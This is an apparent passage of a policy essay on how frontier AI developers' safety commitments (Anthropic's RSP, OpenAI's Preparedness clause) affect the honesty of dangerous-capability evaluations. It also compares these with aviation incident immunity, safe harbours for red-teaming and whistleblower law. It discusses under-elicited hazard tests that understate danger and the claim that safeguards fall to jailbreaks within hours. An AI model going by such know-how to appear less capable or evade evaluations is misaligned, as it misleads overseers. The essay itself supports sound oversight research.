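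In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) gives the best statement of this view from inside a developer. He led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the earlier version, declaring that a model had crossed one of the highest risk thresholds would have required Anthropic to slow or pause its work unilaterally. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He expects the company to find it easier to be honest now that particular conclusions no longer carry excessive penalties.

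Karnofsky's testimony is credible because it embarrasses his employer. But he had pushed for the policy change for a year, and the change freed Anthropic from a burdensome promise. A reader of his post also pointed out that he stands to gain financially, through his marriage, when Anthropic sells shares to the public. He describes pressure to distort results but no case where it did so, since he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls under the old policy.

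The weakest step in the argument is the inference from its two premises to the claim that results are more informative when they carry fewer consequences. Lower stakes give testers less reason to distort a result, but also less reason to work hard for it. On a hazard test, low effort produces a low score and so understates the danger, which is the same error a self-interested developer would make. Curious researchers may still test a model thoroughly, but they have to compete with product teams for computers and staff. Lower stakes therefore help only if someone protects the testing budget.

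It is also hard to separate tests meant for learning about a model from tests that decide whether it can be released. If researchers discover in March that a model can help design a dangerous virus, managers will still know this when they decide in April whether to release it. The researchers are aware of this when they run the test, so it already carries some of the stakes of the release decision. The separation works better early in training, when no launch date has been announced and the company has time to fix problems.

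### The argument for release conditions

Evaluation results protect people only if they affect what developers do. Under a release condition, a developer may release or further train a model only if an evaluation gives a stated result, so a bad result blocks that step. The condition can also get the evaluation funded, because a company that needs a result before launch has a reason to hire the specialists who can produce it.

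Karnofsky provides some of the best evidence for this side too. In 2023 he worked with METR on the idea that a company should promise not to train a model with a given dangerous ability until it had matching safeguards. Fear of embarrassment would make the company hurry to build them. He believes this happened at Anthropic with its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, which includes filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons. Engineers had to build the filters into the company's products and keep their cost low. Other staff had to decide which customers to exempt and make sure that partners who sold access to the models ran the same filters. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's refusals) without a policy that made the whole company responsible for doing so.

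One critic, replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, doubts that the filters would much delay a serious attacker and estimates that about ten hours of effort can defeat the safeguards on any model, but admits having spent only about five hours on the question. Even if the estimate is right, it would suggest only that the safeguards are weak, and the policy could still have made Anthropic work on them.

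Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a promise to pause made it more embarrassing for Anthropic to release a model without adequate safeguards. They add that an actual pause would have shown outsiders that the company took the danger seriously, because pausing is expensive. They doubt that people would react as strongly to a report that called the risk unacceptable and then justified the release.

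The effect of a condition depends on who has to prove what. If a company must stop only when a test shows danger, it can avoid stopping by not testing. From October 2024, Anthropic instead had to make a case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. In May 2025 it could no longer make a good enough case for biological and chemical weapons, so it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards. Nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A rule that required proof of danger would not have obliged it to act. A developer that has the burden of proof must test its models, but it can still use a weak test that makes a model appear safe.

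The choice between the two arguments depends partly on how often a developer would act on a bad result if no rule required it. In the earlier example, a tester with no stake detected 90% of dangerous models, and one who preferred a low result detected 50%. Suppose a release condition makes testers prefer low results but always stops a model they flag, so that it stops half of all dangerous models. Without the condition, testers with no stake find 90%, but if managers hold back only 40% of those, they stop 36% of all dangerous models. Removing the condition is safer only if managers would hold back more than about 56% of the dangerous models they knew about. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that companies sometimes do this, but we can't tell from one case how often.

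The size of the consequence also matters. Anthropic was able to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place, and did so while it was still uncertain. The higher levels would probably have required it to protect its models from theft by governments, and the company cites a RAND report that calls the strongest such standard "currently not possible". A result above those thresholds would in effect have stopped the company's work, perhaps for years. Karnofsky concludes that conditions work best when they set an ambitious target that the company can reach. This is good advice for getting honest results, but it can't be the whole rule, because a model could be dangerous enough to justify a halt that its developer can't afford.

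### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic wrote in its first policy, from September 2023, that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge and separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

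Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. Its models approached the thresholds without clearly passing them, as had happened with biological and chemical weapons. Governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. And one company might not be able to build the highest-level safeguards by itself. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism.

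The pledge always had an escape clause. According to Williams and Freund, the clause originally applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened it to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But the critic who doubted the filters says that Anthropic employees insisted more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another reader wrote in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had made career decisions because of the policy. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave the impression of a firm promise, but says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom.

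Other critics objected less to the decision than to what might follow from it. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought breaking the commitments openly was more honest than breaking them silently later. Chris Painter of METR liked the new risk reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. A company without fixed limits could accept a series of small increases in risk, each of which seems reasonable compared with the last. Williams and Freund prefer an open change to a promise the company wouldn't keep, but they worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will weaken theirs without adding anything in return.

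thezvi also claimed that nothing in the third version is a commitment. This goes too far. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still promises a delay in two situations. If Anthropic is about to have a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are as good. Anthropic decides whether either situation applies, however, and it may end the first kind of delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In a close race, neither promise is likely to hold it back for long.

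Nobody has yet shown whether dropping the pledge made Anthropic's evaluations more accurate. If Karnofsky is right, the company should now be quicker to report that a model has crossed a threshold, and outside reviewers with the same evidence should seldom reach that conclusion first. But the stakes are still higher than the policy change suggests, because customers, investors and regulators read the results, and Anthropic still faces stricter expectations and, in some cases, mandatory outside review when a model is above the research threshold.

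Anthropic also still defines the threshold it has to apply. In July it decided that the threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research isn't crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if the company estimates that progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. It explains that the threshold is meant to capture the start of rapid self-improvement, and that a steady trend could well continue. This is a reasonable argument, but Anthropic's interpretation gives it fewer obligations than the alternative would.

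### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If it did so, it would confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

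OpenAI presented the clause as a response to changes among leading developers. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by withholding the same help. That reasoning is sound when the rival's model is as capable and as easy to use, but weaker when the rival has few customers or charges much more, since OpenAI's release would then make the help available to many more people.

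The clause helps keep evaluations accurate because a company that wants to match a competitor can relax its safeguards openly, without pretending that its own model scored below the threshold. But it also gives OpenAI an incentive to skew other judgements, such as how dangerous the rival's model is and how much risk its own would add. Williams and Freund raise this objection to Anthropic's old escape clause, which gave Anthropic a reason to argue that it added little risk even when it added a lot. OpenAI announced no outside check on its four conditions.

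If every developer adopted such a clause, the least careful one would influence the others' safeguards. Suppose that two companies' safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a third company releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 40%. If "more protective" means more protective than the rival, the first two could reduce their own rate to just above 40%. The requirement not to increase overall risk should prevent a fall that large, but it relies on each company's estimate of its own effect on that risk.

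The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the framework as a whole "isn’t much of a commitment", partly because of how it handles the level of assurance that safeguards must provide. OpenAI has since written a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which says the company will continue to use and change the older framework as its own approach. OpenAI could not relax a legal duty on its own in response to a competitor, unless the law allowed it.

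### Immunity for pilots who report mistakes

Anthropic and OpenAI have both reduced the effect an evaluation result can have on a release. A middle course would keep the consequences for the release but protect the individuals who reveal the problem. Pass-fail marking for the missile officers at Malmstrom was a small step in this direction, and American aviation has gone much further.

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident there. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so since 1976 NASA has collected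 the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA can't use the report to punish the person who sent it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it waives the fine or suspension when all of these conditions apply:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person lacked the competence to hold a licence.
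- The FAA has not found that the person committed another violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they reported it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

The FAA may still record that the violation took place. The immunity covers only the person, so the agency can also ground an unsafe aircraft or change a confusing procedure.

NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. This is good evidence that people will describe their own mistakes to a body they trust, but weaker evidence of how much the immunity increases reporting, because some pilots would have reported anyway and others report mainly when they suspect the FAA has already noticed. NASA warns that the number of reports doesn't measure how often a problem occurs.

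The effect on accidents is even harder to measure. NASA sends out alerts about hazards that pilots and controllers report, but no country compared similar airlines with and without the system. Other safety measures arrived at the same time. After the Dulles crash, for example, the FAA required large airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The reporting system probably helped, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the new equipment.

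An AI developer would find aviation's system of confidential reporting and immunity harder to copy. Thousands of crews fly similar routes, so removing the name from a report usually hides the pilot's identity. If only four people worked on a biology test, their manager could probably guess which of them reported a fault in it. The FAA can also waive its own penalties, but in AI the employer decides whom to promote or dismiss, so immunity would need either a promise from the employer or a law that binds it.

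### Safe harbours and whistleblower law

Outside researchers have asked AI companies for similar protection. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues observed that companies' terms of service forbid much of what safety testers need to do, such as trying to get past a model's refusals. They proposed that companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow their rules for disclosing flaws (a legal safe harbour), and not to close those people's accounts for such work (a technical safe harbour). Because a company might call any unwelcome research bad faith, they suggested that universities or other independent bodies help decide who qualifies, and that researchers be able to appeal.

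Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support. OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft. But in October 2024 the US Copyright Office turned down a request to exempt AI safety research from a law against bypassing digital locks. It found that the obstacles researchers described came mostly from companies' control over accounts, which such an exemption would not change.

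A workshop that month repeated the call for safe harbours. According to Freedom to Tinker, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind contrasted AI with ordinary software, where researchers have established rules for whom to warn about a flaw and when. A flaw in an AI model may also affect every company that builds products on the model, and it isn't clear whom to warn first. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators. In January 2026 HackerOne, a firm that runs programmes for reporting software flaws, published standard wording that companies could adopt to protect good-faith AI research.

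Progress has therefore come mainly through voluntary promises by companies. Charnock and colleagues still list legal protection among the terms that evaluators should agree with a developer before they begin. Even a complete safe harbour would mostly help people who test released models, because outsiders need the developer's permission to access an unreleased one. Protected testing after launch could expose a misleading hazard result, and that prospect would give the developer some reason to be accurate beforehand.

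California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has given employees more specific legal protection since it took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers to retaliate against staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe so. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give people who use it monthly updates on what the company is doing about their report.

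The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with the authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to outside evaluators. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed would therefore have had trouble relying on it for anything they told METR, whatever the true reason for their dismissal. The law also leaves out contractors, as well as employees whose jobs don't involve safety risks, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the authorities.

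The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also cover contractors, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year. From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. These laws mostly protect people who report a breach or a serious danger, and someone who notices that a test was merely careless may not know whether it counts as either.

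### Two days before a launch

A hypothetical developer must add two months of safeguards to any model that solves at least half of 100 hacking tasks. One of its teams reported a score of 30% for a model. Two days before the launch, an engineer on that team notices that the testers gave the model only basic tools and one attempt at each task. She picks ten of the tasks at random and repeats them with better tools, and the model solves six. Repeating all 100 tasks this way would take five days.

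Her evidence casts doubt on the score but is too weak to replace it. If the model's true success rate were 30% even with good tools, it would solve six or more of ten tasks only about 5% of the time. If the true rate were 45%, still below the threshold, it would do so about 26% of the time.

If the company has a release condition but doesn't protect staff, she has good reasons to keep quiet. Reporting the problem would delay the launch by at least three days, perhaps two months, and would embarrass the colleague who set up the test. If the full repeat gave 45%, people would remember that she had held up the launch for nothing. If she stayed silent, probably nobody would find out. She might report it anyway, out of conscience or concern for the people a dangerous model could harm. But she could also persuade herself that six out of ten was luck, and never feel that she had hidden anything.

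Without a release condition, she can speak much more freely. The company launches on time, repeats the test the following week and publishes the corrected score. If that score is 55%, though, the public has already had the model for several days. The company can still add safeguards if it runs the model on its own computers, but it can't take back copies that people have downloaded.

A clause like OpenAI's would help her only if a competitor had just released a similar model without safeguards. Managers could then accept her result and relax the requirement, but they would still need to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment, which would be hard to do properly in two days.

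At Anthropic, the July policy would let her report anonymously to the officer in charge of the policy or to an executive outside that officer's chain of command. The company promises to investigate promptly and to protect her from retaliation. She could argue that the weak setup breaks its commitment to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. She would have had a clearer rule to cite before October 2024, when the policy still specified how much computing power testers should use for elicitation. Anthropic replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the effort of likely attackers because it found that specific methods became outdated. In most circumstances, the current policy would not require managers to postpone the launch while they investigated.

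California's law would give her another option, although it is uncertain how a court would treat her case. The law probably covers her because her job is to assess risks, but six solved tasks may not give her reasonable cause to believe in a specific and substantial danger. Her argument would be stronger if the company published the 30% score as a measure of the model's full ability, because the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It excuses statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, so she should tell her manager about the weak setup in writing before the launch. Once managers know about it, they will find it harder to claim good faith if they publish the score without a correction.

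Under the middle course, the company would keep the release condition and add a rule modelled on the pilots' immunity. Nobody who reported an honest mistake in a test within ten days could lose pay, promotion or their job because of it, including the colleague who set up the test. A second evaluator would also repeat a random sample of tests after each launch. The first evaluator would then have a selfish reason to report as well as a conscientious one, because she would have no protection if she stayed silent and the second evaluator discovered the weak setup. She would need to report to someone inside the company who could stop the launch that day, since an outside agency that takes several days to read each report would be too slow.

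Protecting an evaluator from discipline when she reports a mistake in a hazard test would not be enough if her whole team lost a bonus when the launch slipped. She would know that reporting it would cost her colleagues money. The company would have to pay the bonus even if the launch was late, or stop tying it to the date. It would still lose revenue from the delay, so it might prefer to staff the test with people who don't look for such mistakes. It could avoid much of that loss by finishing its hazard tests a week earlier, which would leave time for a five-day repeat before the launch.
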